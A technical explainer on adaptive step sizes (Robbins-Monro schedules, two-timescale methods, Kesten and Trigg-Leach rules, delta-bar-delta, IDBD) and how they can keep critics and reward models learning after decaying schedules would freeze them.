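# Adaptive step sizes that can reopen learning in critics and reward models

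## What is a step size, and how does a decaying one freeze learning?

A step size is the number that sets how far a learning system moves its internal weights in response to an error. Many machine-learning systems learn from a stream of examples by making a prediction, comparing it with what happened, and shifting their weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. One surprising example can change the next prediction a lot if the step size is large, but hardly at all if it is tiny. The step size is often called the "learning rate", but Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, prefer "step size" because a large one does not always mean fast learning.

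Engineers commonly start with a large step size and shrink it during training, which averages out noise in the data. But once the steps are small enough, new data hardly moves the weights, so whatever the system has learned stays in place, even if it is wrong. Adaptive step-size methods instead compute the step size from the errors, so a weight that had nearly stopped changing can start changing again.

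This matters most for agents built from separately trained components, such as a critic and a reward model. The critic predicts how much reward lies ahead, and the agent uses that prediction to judge its actions, so a mistake in the critic makes the agent misjudge how to reach its goal. The reward model supplies the reward itself, and engineers train it on human or other feedback, such as people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Because they then train the agent to maximise the reward model's output, a mistake in that model changes the agent's goal.

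### The delta rule

Suppose a learner has to estimate a single number from noisy observations. It keeps one weight $w$, its current estimate. When observation $y_t$ arrives, the error is $\delta_t = y_t - w_t$, and the learner updates

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\delta_t ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the estimate is 4, the observation is 9 and the step size is 0.1, then the error is 5 and the new estimate is 4.5. One update has removed a tenth of the error.

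With many weights the prediction is a weighted sum of inputs, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, and each weight moves in proportion to its own input:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i .$$

This is the delta rule, or least mean square (LMS) rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960. If two weights start at 0, with inputs 1 and 2, a target of 10 and a step size of 0.1 each, the error is 10. The first weight rises by $0.1 \times 10 \times 1 = 1$ and the second by $0.1 \times 10 \times 2 = 2$, so the prediction for the same inputs becomes $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. The update removes half the error, even though each step size is only 0.1. In general, one update removes a fraction $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2$ of the error. This fraction, called the effective step size, depends on the inputs as well as the step sizes, and if it exceeds 1, the new prediction overshoots the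 target.

A simple critic or reward model can learn this way. The inputs describe a situation or an answer, and the target is the reward that followed or the score a person gave. Deep networks replace $\delta x_i$ with a gradient that is harder to compute, but the step size still multiplies it. Since every weight can have its own step size, some weights can freeze while others keep learning.

### Sample averages and the Robbins-Monro conditions

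The most natural decaying step size is one that people use without thinking of it as a step size at all. The average of $n$ observations equals the average of the first $n-1$, plus a correction:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(y_n - w_{n-1}).$$

The running average of the observations 2, 4 and 9 goes from 2 to 3 to 5. At the last observation the error is 9 − 3 = 6, and the average moves by 2, a third of that error. In general, the $n$th observation moves the average by $1/n$ of the error, so a sample average is the delta rule with step size $1/n$.

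Monte Carlo methods for value prediction use the same schedule. They estimate the value of a state by averaging the total reward that followed each visit to it. As Sutton and Singh (1994) point out in *On Bias and Step Size in Temporal-Difference Learning*, this means using a step size of $1/n_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of visits to state $s$. Because each state has its own count, a rarely visited state still learns in large steps long after the steps for a familiar one have become very small.

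The general theory of such schedules goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. Their problem was to find the level of some input at which an experiment gives a desired average response, when every single response is noisy. One of their applications is estimating a quantile from yes-or-no data, as in drug testing. To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, start with a guess, lower the next dose by $a_n/2$ after a response, and raise it by $a_n/2$ after a non-response. The delta rule with one weight is a special case of their procedure. In the form now standard, the conditions on the step sizes $a_n$ are

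$$\sum_n a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty .$$

The first condition lets the steps add up to any distance, so the estimate can recover from a bad starting guess. The second ensures that the steps shrink fast enough for the effect of noise to fade.

The proof rests on one piece of bookkeeping, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the right answer. Each update adds to it a noise term of at most a constant times $a_n^2$, and subtracts a pull towards the answer in proportion to $a_n$. Because the squares have a finite sum, the noise adds only a finite amount in total. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the total pull must be finite as well. But if the estimate stayed away from the answer for good, the infinite sum of the $a_n$ would make the total pull infinite. So the distance goes to zero. (Robbins and Monro wrote the first condition differently, with each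 $a_n$ divided by the sum of the steps before it, because in their setting the pull can weaken relative to the distance when the estimate strays far off. For positive step sizes the two versions are equivalent: one sum is infinite exactly when the other is.)

For a fixed target, a step size that decays this way is much better than a constant one, because the estimate is guaranteed to converge to the right answer from any starting point. A constant step size has no such guarantee, since the squares of a constant add up to infinity. With a constant step size of 0.1 and independent noise, the estimate never stops fluctuating, and its standard deviation settles at about 23% of the noise's. The standard deviation of the sample average falls to 1% of the noise's after 10,000 observations.

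### Three schedules after a jump

The target now stays at 0 for 10,000 observations, then jumps to 1 and remains there. There is no noise, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and each learner starts at 0, so all of them are exactly right until the jump. The table shows the share of the gap that each learner has closed at various points after the jump.

| Schedule | Step size at the jump | 7 more observations | 1,000 more | 10,000 more | Ever |
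|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average, $1/n$ | 0.0001 | 0.07% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 100% (nearly) | 100% (nearly) | 100% |
| Exponential, $0.1 \times 0.999^t$ | 0.0000045 | 0.003% | 0.29% | 0.45% | 0.45% |

The sample average after $m$ further observations is $m/(10{,}000+m)$. Each old 0 counts as much as each new 1, so it takes 10,000 ones to close half the gap and 90,000 to close 90% of it. With the constant step size, $0.9^m$ of the gap remains after $m$ observations, which is less than half after seven.

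The exponential schedule's step sizes, by contrast, have a finite sum of about 100. Those left after the jump add up to 0.0045, so the learner can close only about 0.45% of the gap, however many ones arrive.

After the target jumps, the fraction of the gap that remains is the product of the factors $(1-\alpha_t)$. For step sizes below 1, that product goes to zero exactly when the remaining step sizes sum to infinity, which is again the first Robbins-Monro condition. The sample average meets this condition, so it learns slowly but will always reach the new target with enough new data. The exponential schedule violates the condition and is already frozen by the time of the jump.

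The infinite sum guarantees that the estimate eventually reaches a new target, but this can take too long to be useful. A sample average over ten million observations needs ten million more to get halfway. If the component will never see that many, "nearly frozen" is a fair description. The guarantee also helps little if the target keeps moving. Suppose the target drops back to 0 after 10,000 ones. The sample average will have only just reached halfway, so it will have been off by at least half the jump for that entire stretch.

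A schedule that eventually freezes learning can also seem to work well for a long time. From about the 10th observation to about the 6,500th, the exponential schedule above takes larger steps than the sample average, so it would seem more adaptable in an early comparison. If the jump had come after 1,000 observations, the exponential learner would have closed nearly the whole gap. After 5,000, it could still have closed 49% of it.

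### Two timescales

Noise is one reason to let a component slow down. Another appears when two components learn from each other. A critic evaluates the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the policy changes in response to the critic's evaluations, so each is a moving target for the other. One could hold the first still, train the second until it settles, nudge the first, and repeat. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, call this a sound approach, but one that needs longer and longer waits between nudges. Two-timescale algorithms avoid the waits by updating both components at every step with very different step sizes:

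$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \beta_k\,F(\theta_k, r_k, V_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k + \gamma_k\,G(\theta_k, r_k, W_k).$$

Here $\theta$ is the slow component, $r$ the fast one, $F$ and $G$ are their updates, and $V$ and $W$ are noise. How small $\beta_k$ has to be next to $\gamma_k$ depends on functions that nobody knows in advance, so the safe choice is to let the ratio vanish:

$$\frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k} \to 0 .$$

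The slow component is then "quasi-static", meaning that it moves so little while the fast one settles that the fast one can treat it as constant. The slow component can in turn learn as if the fast one had already settled. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, combines the vanishing ratio with the Robbins-Monro conditions on *both* sequences. The slow component must therefore never freeze, which rules out the schedule $0.1 \times 0.999^t$.

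The gap between the fast and slow step sizes can be small. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) gives $1/(n+1)$ for the slow component and $\log(n+2)/(n+2)$ for the fast one as a valid pair. With this pair, the fast steps are about nine times the slow ones after 10,000 updates and about fourteen times after a million. The schedules of Konda and Tsitsiklis allow a wider gap. If the fast steps shrink as $k^{-0.6}$ and the slow ones as $k^{-1}$ from the same start, the fast steps are about 40 times the slow ones after 10,000 updates and about 250 times after a million.

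In the standard actor-critic design, the policy (the "actor") learns slowly and the critic learns fast, which is the opposite of a slowly hardening critic. Bhatnagar and colleagues showed that the reverse order also works. With a slow critic and a fast policy, the algorithm imitates value iteration, a classical method that repeatedly improves a table of values. They proved that in the tabular case it converges to within any chosen margin of the optimum, and in their experiments it did about as well as the standard order in accuracy and computing effort. Some newer designs use both a fast and a slow critic. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) combines a fast critic, an actor and a slow critic on three timescales. The slow critic's step size decays fastest, which keeps its value estimates nearly constant while the other two learn.

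A policy is trained to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so it cannot settle while the scoring keeps changing. If the reward model's step size decays faster than the policy's, the policy faces a nearly fixed objective, and the noise in individual human judgements averages out as well. This argument extends the critic results by analogy. Those results concern estimates of a reward that the environment defines, and they do not show that a slow reward model will end up with the right reward.

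The usual convergence theorem assumes that each component has a unique stable resting point given the other. Borkar notes that this can fail in reinforcement learning and for non-convex losses (those with several separate minima, as deep networks have). In those cases, his more general theorem limits the slow component's long-run path to a certain set of trajectories but does not determine a single end point.

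*Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a convergence bound for algorithms that use two decaying step sizes. The run length required by the bound grows sharply if the step sizes decay too slowly to suppress noise, so fast that progress stalls, or at rates too similar to keep the two timescales separate.

Timescale separation does not strictly require decay, which matters when an objective must be stable but still able to change. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses constant step sizes, with $\varepsilon$ for the slow variable and $\eta$ for the fast one. The ratio $\varepsilon/\eta$ measures how far the slow variable moves in one unit of fast time, and a small ratio separates the two timescales. Because $\eta$ is constant, the fluctuations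 never vanish, and their size depends on $\eta$. A component with a small constant step size therefore stays quasi-static relative to its partner without freezing, but it never becomes as precise as a sample average.

### The limits of a fixed schedule

All of these schedules, decaying or constant, are set before any data arrive. Robbins and Monro define theirs as "a fixed sequence of positive constants", and Konda and Tsitsiklis assume step sizes that are deterministic and never increase. The ten-thousandth step is therefore the same size whether the reward model is exactly right or has just become badly wrong. In the jump example, the error's rise from 0 to 1 had no effect on the next step size.

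A step size that decays to zero is harmless if the aim is to converge on a fixed point. Degris and colleagues contrast this with continual learning, in which a system has to keep adapting to the latest data for its whole life. There, the decay shrinks the changes "until further adaptation becomes impossible". An engineer can restart the schedule by hand, but only after someone notices that the component is wrong. If all the weights share one step size, a restart also makes every weight easier to change, including the ones that were right. Error-driven step sizes are based on the idea that errors, unlike elapsed time, might show which weights need to change.

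## How can a learner tell systematic error from noise?

A single error is weak evidence that a weight needs to change. If the estimate is 4 and the next observation is 9, the target may have moved, or the observation may be noisy. Later errors help distinguish the two. If they are also positive, the estimate is probably lagging behind the target and the step size is too small. If they alternate in sign, the estimate is probably overshooting or chasing noise, and the step size is too large. Gluck, Glauthier and Sutton (1992), in *Adaptation of Cue-Specific Learning Rates in Network Models of Human Category Learning*, describe the goal as zero correlation between successive weight changes.

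A short calculation shows why the signs matter. With one weight, the next error is $\delta_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - w_t - \alpha\delta_t$, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\tfrac12\,\delta_{t+1}^2 = -\,\delta_t\,\delta_{t+1} .$$

If two successive errors are +5 and +3, the derivative is −15, so a slightly larger step would have reduced the second error. If they are +5 and −3, a slightly smaller step would have reduced it.

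### Noise and change

Errors grow both when observations get noisier and when the target starts moving faster. The step size should fall when observations get noisier, because each one is less reliable, but rise when the target moves faster, because old observations go out of date sooner.

A simple test case makes this exact. The target $z$ follows a random walk, and the learner observes it with noise of variance 1:

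$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad y_t = z_t + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

Degris and colleagues give the best step size for this problem, which they credit to work by Sutton in 1981:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{-\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ this is $(-0.01 + \sqrt{0.0401})/2 \approx 0.095$. For $\sigma = 1$ it is about 0.618, and for $\sigma = 3$ about 0.908. The learner should average over many observations when the target drifts slowly, and almost replace its estimate with each new observation when the target drifts fast.

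The formula is the long-run gain of a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. Let $P$ be the variance of the estimate's error just before an observation. The Kalman gain, which serves as the step size, is $K = P/(P+1)$, the estimate's share of the total uncertainty. The update reduces the variance to $(1-K)P$, which here equals $K$, and the target's next move adds $\sigma^2$. Once the gain has settled, $P = K + \sigma^2$, and substituting this into the definition of $K$ gives $K^2 + \sigma^2 K - \sigma^2 = 0$. The positive root is $\alpha^*$. If the target never moves and the learner starts with no prior knowledge, the gain is instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the estimate is again the sample average. *Adaptive stepsizes for recursive estimation with applications in approximate dynamic programming* (George and Powell, 2006) states as a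 theorem that $1/n$ is optimal for a fixed mean.

When the noise variance is not 1, only the ratio of drift variance to noise variance matters. The table shows what this means for errors of a given size.

| Drift per step ($\sigma$) | Standard deviation of noise | Standard deviation of errors | Best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.30 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 3.30 | 0.30 |

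Either faster drift or more noise can double the typical error in the first row. The errors in the last two rows are equally large, but one learner should take steps three times as big as the other's, so a rule based only on error size can't set both step sizes correctly.

RMSProp, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, so larger errors shrink its step size. Degris and colleagues ran it on the random walk for a million steps, drawing a new $\sigma$ between 0 and 3 every 50,000 steps. The noise stayed constant, so larger errors always meant faster drift, and RMSProp reduced the step size when it should have raised it. The opposite rule, raising the step size whenever errors grow, would also change it in the wrong direction if only the noise varied.

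The correlation between successive errors can separate systematic error from noise. For a target that drifts with $\sigma = 1$ under unit noise, the correlation is 0.74 at a constant step size of 0.1, zero at 0.618, and −0.25 at 0.9. If the target is fixed, the correlation is $-\alpha/2$, which is negative at every step size $\alpha$, so the step size should keep shrinking. But the correlation becomes very weak as the step size shrinks. With a fixed target and a step size of 0.001, it is only −0.0005, so about half of all successive errors in a nearly frozen component will share a sign even if nothing is wrong.

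This assumes that the noise is independent from one observation to the next. If one unusually strict person scores 200 answers in a row, a reward model's errors will tend to share a sign even though people in general have not changed their minds. Someone could also produce such a run on purpose. A learner cannot distinguish either case from a real change using error signs alone.

A Kalman filter gets the step size right if it is given the variances of the drift and the noise. Adaptive step sizes are useful because those variances are often unknown. *Gain Adaptation Beats Least Squares?* (1992) lists as an advantage of its adaptive methods that they don't need a complete statistical model of how the target varies.

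### Kesten's rule

Kesten (1958), in *Accelerated Stochastic Approximation*, reasoned that frequent sign changes in the error suggest that the estimate is close to the answer, while few suggest that it is still far away. His rule uses a decaying schedule that meets the Robbins-Monro conditions, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, but the learner moves to the next step size only when the error changes sign. If the first six errors have the signs + + + − − +, there have been two changes, so the step size is 1/3. A sample average would already be at 1/6.

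The rule helps a little after a jump. Suppose the target stays at 0 for 10,000 observations, as in the earlier example, but with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. About half of the errors change sign, so the step size falls to about 1/5,000. When the target jumps to 1, the errors become consistently positive, so the step size stops falling. The learner closes half the gap after about 3,500 more observations, compared with 10,000 for the sample average.

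Kesten's rule can delay the freezing of learning but cannot reopen it, because the step size can only fall or stay the same, as Plakhov and Cruz (2005) point out in *A stochastic approximation algorithm with multiplicative step size adaptation*. However, Kesten proved that the rule's estimate converges to the right answer with probability 1.

George and Powell credit Saridis (1970) with extending the idea by raising the step size when consecutive errors share a sign. Sutton remarked in *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks* (1986) that this half of the idea had long received little attention.

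Plakhov and Cruz analysed a version of it that multiplies the step size by $u > 1$ when two successive errors share a sign and by $d < 1$ when they do not, up to a fixed maximum. Near the solution, with symmetric noise, each case happens about half the time, so the step size shrinks on average if $ud < 1$ and grows if $ud > 1$. They proved that the estimate converges when $ud < 1$ and diverges when $ud > 1$.

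Convergence here does not guarantee the right answer. The step sizes shrink geometrically, so they have a finite sum and the estimate can get stuck on the way, like the exponential schedule in the earlier example. Where it can get stuck depends on how often successive errors share a sign. The step size shrinks whenever that share is below

$$k = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{\ln(u/d)} .$$

With $u = 1.1$ and $d = 0.85$, the threshold is 63% of successive error pairs sharing a sign. If three errors in four are positive and the noise is independent, only 62.5% of pairs do, so the step size keeps falling and the component freezes while most of its errors still have the same sign. Setting $d = 0.9$ lowers the threshold to 52.5%, which lets the rule detect smaller systematic errors but slows convergence.

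The multiplicative rule has this trade-off, but not every rule that can raise a step size does. In *A stochastic approximation algorithm with step size adaptation*, Plakhov and Cruz proved that another family of rules, in which the step size generally rises after errors of the same sign, converges to the right answer.

### The Trigg-Leach rule

Forecasters met the same problem in predicting things like product demand. They often used exponential smoothing, which is the delta rule with one weight and a constant step size, and their forecasts lagged when demand changed abruptly. Some of them computed a "tracking signal" from the errors and reset the model when the signal went outside set limits. Trigg and Leach (1967), in *Exponential Smoothing with an Adaptive Response Rate*, used the absolute value of the signal as the step size itself:

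$$E_t = (1-\varphi)E_{t-1} + \varphi\,\delta_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\varphi)M_{t-1} + \varphi\,|\delta_t|, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{|E_t|}{M_t}.$$

$E$ is the smoothed error and $M$ is the smoothed absolute error. Positive and negative errors cancel in $E$ but not in $M$, so the ratio $|E|/M$ is near 0 when the errors cancel and reaches 1 when they all have the same sign. Making every error ten times larger doesn't change the ratio.

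This step size can rise again very quickly. Suppose $\varphi = 0.1$ and the errors have averaged 0.1 in size but cancelled out, so $M = 0.1$ and $E = 0$. An error of 1 then raises $E$ to 0.1 and $M$ to 0.19, and the step size jumps from 0 to 0.53. Trigg and Leach reported that their system reacted much faster to sudden changes and could still filter out random noise.

However, a single outlier of the same size has the same effect, pulling the estimate more than halfway towards it. The estimate also keeps moving when it should settle. With $\varphi = 0.1$ and independent errors, chance imbalances between positive and negative errors keep the step size at about 0.2 on average, although the best long-run value for a fixed target is 0. A smaller $\varphi$ reduces both problems, but the step size then takes longer to rise after a real change.

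### Delta-bar-delta

In a network with many weights, one step size is rarely right for all of them. Sutton explained this with "ravines" in the error surface, where the error is steep in one direction and slopes gently in another. A shared step size must be small enough to avoid instability in the steep direction, so progress along the gentle slope is very slow. The gradient is also largest in the steep direction, where steps should be smallest, so its size is a poor guide to how far to step.

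In *Increased Rates of Convergence Through Learning Rate Adaptation*, Jacobs (1987; journal version 1988) proposed giving every weight its own step size that varies over time. His delta-bar-delta rule compares each weight's current gradient with a running average of its past gradients. If they have the same sign, the rule adds a constant $\kappa$ to that weight's step size. If they have opposite signs, it multiplies the step size by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is a fraction such as 0.1. Adding a constant keeps the step size from growing too fast, while multiplying reduces it quickly without making it negative.

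With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, ten agreements raise a step size from 0.1 to 0.2, and seven disagreements bring it back to just below 0.1. A step size of one millionth rises to 0.01 after a single agreement, so a weight that has nearly stopped learning can start again almost at once.

That also makes it hard for a weight to freeze in the first place. If noise alone determines the signs, they agree about as often as they disagree, and the increases balance the cuts when the step size is near $\kappa/\rho = 0.1$. Darken and Moody tried these same settings in *Towards Faster Stochastic Gradient Search* (1991), on a linear learner with two weights and noisy targets. The step size rose from its initial 0.1 and then levelled off, and the weights hovered around the solution without converging. Jacobs had developed the rule for gradients without noise. *A survey of deep learning optimizers*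 (2022) recommends one remedy, averaging each gradient over a larger batch of examples, which makes sampling error less likely to determine its sign.

Another failure occurs when two weights need to move together. If the error surface has a ravine that runs diagonally to the two weight axes, both gradients can keep changing sign as the weights bounce across it. The rule then cuts both step sizes, although larger coordinated steps along the ravine would be better. Sutton expected diagonal ravines to be less common than ones that line up with individual weights, because the structure of a network naturally produces the aligned kind.

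Darken and Moody suggested a measure that divides the average of a weight's last $T$ changes by their standard deviation and multiplies the result by $\sqrt T$. For independent noise, the measure is usually around 1 in size or less, but a small systematic push makes it grow as $T$ increases. If the average push is two-thirds of the noise's standard deviation, the measure reaches about 7 after 100 changes. The multiplicative rule with $u = 1.1$ and $d = 0.85$ would treat the same push as noise and keep shrinking the step size, because it only compares one error with the next. Using more changes makes it possible to detect a smaller systematic error, but the learner has to wait longer to collect them. Darken and Moody used their measure to test whether a decaying schedule was too small and left its use in an adaptive rule for later work.

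### Animals and people

Psychologists have studied the same problem by asking how much an animal learns about a cue from each experience. *A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) proposes that a cue's "associability", which acts like a step size, depends on the absolute size of the error the last time the cue appeared. An animal that can already predict what follows a cue should therefore learn little more about it.

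Hall and Pearce had found such an effect in rats in 1979. They repeatedly followed a tone with a weak shock and then switched to a stronger one. These rats learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats without the earlier training on the tone. In a 1982 experiment, Hall and Pearce left out the weak shock on a few trials just before the switch, and the rats then learned about the stronger shock faster. The surprise seems to have reopened learning about the tone. But because the Pearce-Hall model uses error size, it has the weakness described above, and random outcomes would keep associability high even if their probabilities never changed.

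Gluck and colleagues tested per-cue step sizes on human data from an experiment by Hurwitz. Participants sorted words of an invented language into two categories. Each word had four two-valued features, and the category depended on whether two particular features matched. The other two were irrelevant, but the words in each of four blocks of 80 trials were chosen so that these features also seemed to predict the category. Participants could discover that this pattern was false only when the block changed. A network with one fixed step size got noticeably worse when the third block began, while the participants kept improving. A network that used incremental delta-bar-delta to adapt a separate step size for each input also kept improving. By the end of the second block, it had reduced the weights on the irrelevant features to almost zero. Such a rule can therefore reproduce this behaviour,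 but other ways of learning to ignore irrelevant features might too.

Behrens and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World*, tested whether people adjust their step size to the rate of change. Eighteen participants in a brain scanner repeatedly chose between a blue and a green option. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the better option was correct 80% of the time, but the two options swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. The participants' estimated step sizes were higher in the volatile phase, as they should be. When participants saw the outcomes, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked the estimated rate of change. The experiment shows that people respond to change. It doesn't show that they can tell change from noise, because randomness was nearly the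 same in both phases.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A Model for Learning Based on the Joint Estimation of Stochasticity and Volatility*, addressed that harder problem with a model that estimates noise and change at the same time. Both make outcomes more variable, but the model can distinguish them because change makes successive outcomes more alike and noise makes them less so. The more of an error the model attributes to one, the less it attributes to the other. When Piray and Daw stopped the model from estimating noise, it treated noise as change and *raised* its step size as outcomes got noisier. They proposed that a similar confusion could explain some findings about learning in people with anxiety.

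The 2021 results came from simulations, including simulations of earlier experiments. In 2024, Piray and Daw ran two large experiments that varied both noise and change and gave participants only the outcomes to learn from. On average, people raised their step sizes when the target changed faster and lowered them when the observations were noisier.

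## How does incremental delta-bar-delta set a step size for each weight?

In Jacobs's delta-bar-delta rule, an engineer chooses how much each agreement or disagreement between gradients changes a step size, and noise alone can keep the step sizes high. *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) replaced those fixed amounts with a calculation. Its algorithm, incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), estimates how the current error would differ if a weight's step size had been slightly larger all along, then moves the step size in the direction that would have reduced the squared error. The derivative used in this estimate is called a meta-gradient because it is taken with respect to a setting of the learning process instead of a weight. The meta-step size, $\theta$, sets how far each meta-gradient moves the step size.

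### The derivation

The simplest version uses only the current and previous updates, like the earlier one-weight calculation with two successive errors. With many weights, it becomes the delta-delta rule, which adds $\theta\,(\delta_t x_{i,t})(\delta_{t-1}x_{i,t-1})$ to each step size. *Automatic Step-Size Adaptation in Incremental Supervised Learning* (Mahmood, 2010) describes several faults in this rule. The two factors in parentheses are noisy gradients, so their product is very noisy. The step size can become negative, and because the changes are additive, it can take a long time to reach a suitable value. If an input alternates between 0 and 1, one of the factors is always zero and the step size never changes. The rule also accounts only for a step size's effect on the next value of the weight, although it affects every later value too.

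IDBD stores the logarithm of each step size, $\beta_i$, and changes that:

$$\alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}.$$

Adding 0.1 to $\beta_i$ raises the step size by about 10.5%, whether the step size was 0.5 or one millionth, and the step size is never negative for any value of $\beta_i$.

The next task is to find out which way to move $\beta_i$. It affects the error only through the weights, so

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_i}\,\tfrac12\delta^2 \;=\; \delta\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial \beta_i} \;\approx\; \delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial \beta_i}.$$

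This derivative describes the effect of a small change in $\beta_i$ at every past step, so $h_i$ measures how much higher the weight would be now if its step size had always been slightly larger.

IDBD's approximation keeps only the effect of each $\beta_i$ on its own weight. An exact calculation would track the effect of every $\beta$ on every weight, which for a million weights means a trillion derivatives instead of a million. If two inputs always appear together, a larger step on the first weight leaves less error for the second to correct, and IDBD doesn't count that effect. The omission matters little when the inputs are independent and more when they are correlated. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) describes the derivations of several algorithms in this family as heuristic, which makes it difficult to extend them beyond linear learners.

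The algorithm must also keep $h_i$ up to date. The weight update is $w_i \leftarrow w_i + e^{\beta_i}\delta x_i$. If $\beta_i had always been slightly higher, the new weight would differ for three reasons, measured per unit of $\beta_i$. The old weight would differ by $h_i$. The larger step size would change the current step by $\alpha_i\delta x_i$. The difference in the old weight would also change the error, which would change the current step by $-\alpha_i x_i^2 h_i$. The new $h_i$ is the sum of these changes, $h_i(1-\alpha_i x_i^2) + \alpha_i\delta x_i$.

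### The full updates

For each new example, IDBD computes the error $\delta$ and then runs four lines for every weight:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i$$

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i}$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

$$h_i \leftarrow \big(1-\alpha_i x_i^2\big)^+ h_i + \delta\,\alpha_i\,x_i$$

The first line compares the weight's current gradient, $\delta x_i$, with the trace $h_i$, a fading sum of the weight's recent changes. If the two have the same sign, the gradient is still pushing the weight in the direction it has been moving, and $\beta_i$ rises. If they have opposite signs, $\beta_i$ falls. The second line converts $\beta_i$ into a step size, and the third is the ordinary delta rule.

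The fourth line lets old changes fade and adds the new one. The symbol $(\cdot)^+$ replaces a negative number with zero, so a very large step erases the old trace instead of reversing its sign. When an input is 0, its trace stays the same, so the comparison still works for an input that alternates between 0 and 1. The step size also affects how many past updates the trace covers. With an input of 1, it covers roughly the last ten updates at a step size of 0.1 and the last thousand at 0.001. A smaller step size therefore extends the comparison over more updates, which helps it detect a smaller systematic error.

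For example, a single weight starts at 0, with input 1, a constant target of 1, a step size of 0.1 and a meta-step size of 0.1.

| Observation | Error | Trace before the update | Step size | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.1009 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.809 | 0.181 | 0.1024 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.245 | 0.1042 | 0.349 |

At the second observation, $\beta$ rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$, so the step size grows by about 0.9%. The increases get larger while the trace builds up, then get smaller as the error shrinks. Once no error is left, the step size stays at about 0.125, since IDBD changes it only in response to error and does not shrink it merely because time has passed.

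If the target alternates between 1 and −1 instead, the step size falls from 0.1000 to 0.0989, 0.0987 and then 0.0978. At the second observation, the error is −1.1 while the trace is still +0.1, so their product is negative and the step size shrinks.

### Where the step size settles

When the target is fixed and each observation carries independent noise of variance 1, IDBD keeps shrinking the step size. For a single weight with input 1 and a small meta-step size $\theta$, $\beta$ changes by about $-\theta\alpha/4$ per observation on average, so the step size is roughly $4/(\theta t)$ after $t$ observations. With $\theta = 0.01$, a million observations bring it down to about 0.0004, compared with 0.000001 for a sample average. The proportional cuts get smaller as the step size does, so IDBD avoids the geometric collapse of Plakhov and Cruz's multiplicative rule. Its step sizes shrink in proportion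 to $1/t$, like those of the sample average, so they still add up to infinity.

If the target follows a random walk, the step size should settle well above zero. The best step size for that problem is the Kalman gain, at which each error is uncorrelated with all earlier ones. The trace is a weighted sum of earlier errors, so $\delta h$ averages zero at the Kalman gain and $\beta$ stops drifting. The average is positive when the step size is smaller than the gain and negative when it is larger. IDBD therefore moves towards the Kalman gain without knowing the variance of either the drift or the noise.

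This works less well for a learner with too little memory to store its estimate exactly. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models the loss of precision as extra noise in the stored estimate. Standard IDBD finds the best step size for a given amount of that noise, but that step size is not the best for the learner's limited capacity. The paper derives a modified IDBD that finds the best step size for that capacity, but leaves open how to do the same for practical agents.

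All of this could be done with one step size shared by every weight, which would need far less bookkeeping. But Yao (2022), in *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning*, proved a limit on how much that can help. On a quadratic loss whose steepest direction curves $L$ and whose gentlest curves $\mu$, learning a single step size by meta-gradient cannot shrink the loss faster than by the factor

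$$1 - \frac{4\mu L}{(\mu+L)^2}$$

per step. If the steepest direction curves 100 times as sharply as the gentlest, this factor is about 0.96, so each step removes at most 4% of the remaining loss.

### The weight-flipping task

Sutton tested IDBD on a task in which only some weights need to keep learning. Each example has 20 random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner has to predict a weighted sum of them. Fifteen of the true weights are always 0. The other five are +1 or −1, and every 20 examples one of them changes sign. Sutton reported that IDBD did better than the ordinary delta rule and that it found the optimal step sizes.

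The irrelevant inputs slow learning because every weight shares the same error. When one of the five true weights flips, the resulting errors also change the other 19 weights, including the 15 that should stay at 0. The shared step size must be small to limit these changes. With 20 inputs of variance 1, a step size of 0.05 for each weight already gives an average effective step size of 1. If the step sizes of the 15 irrelevant weights fall to zero, the other five weights can learn faster, because their step sizes can rise to 0.2 before the average reaches 1.

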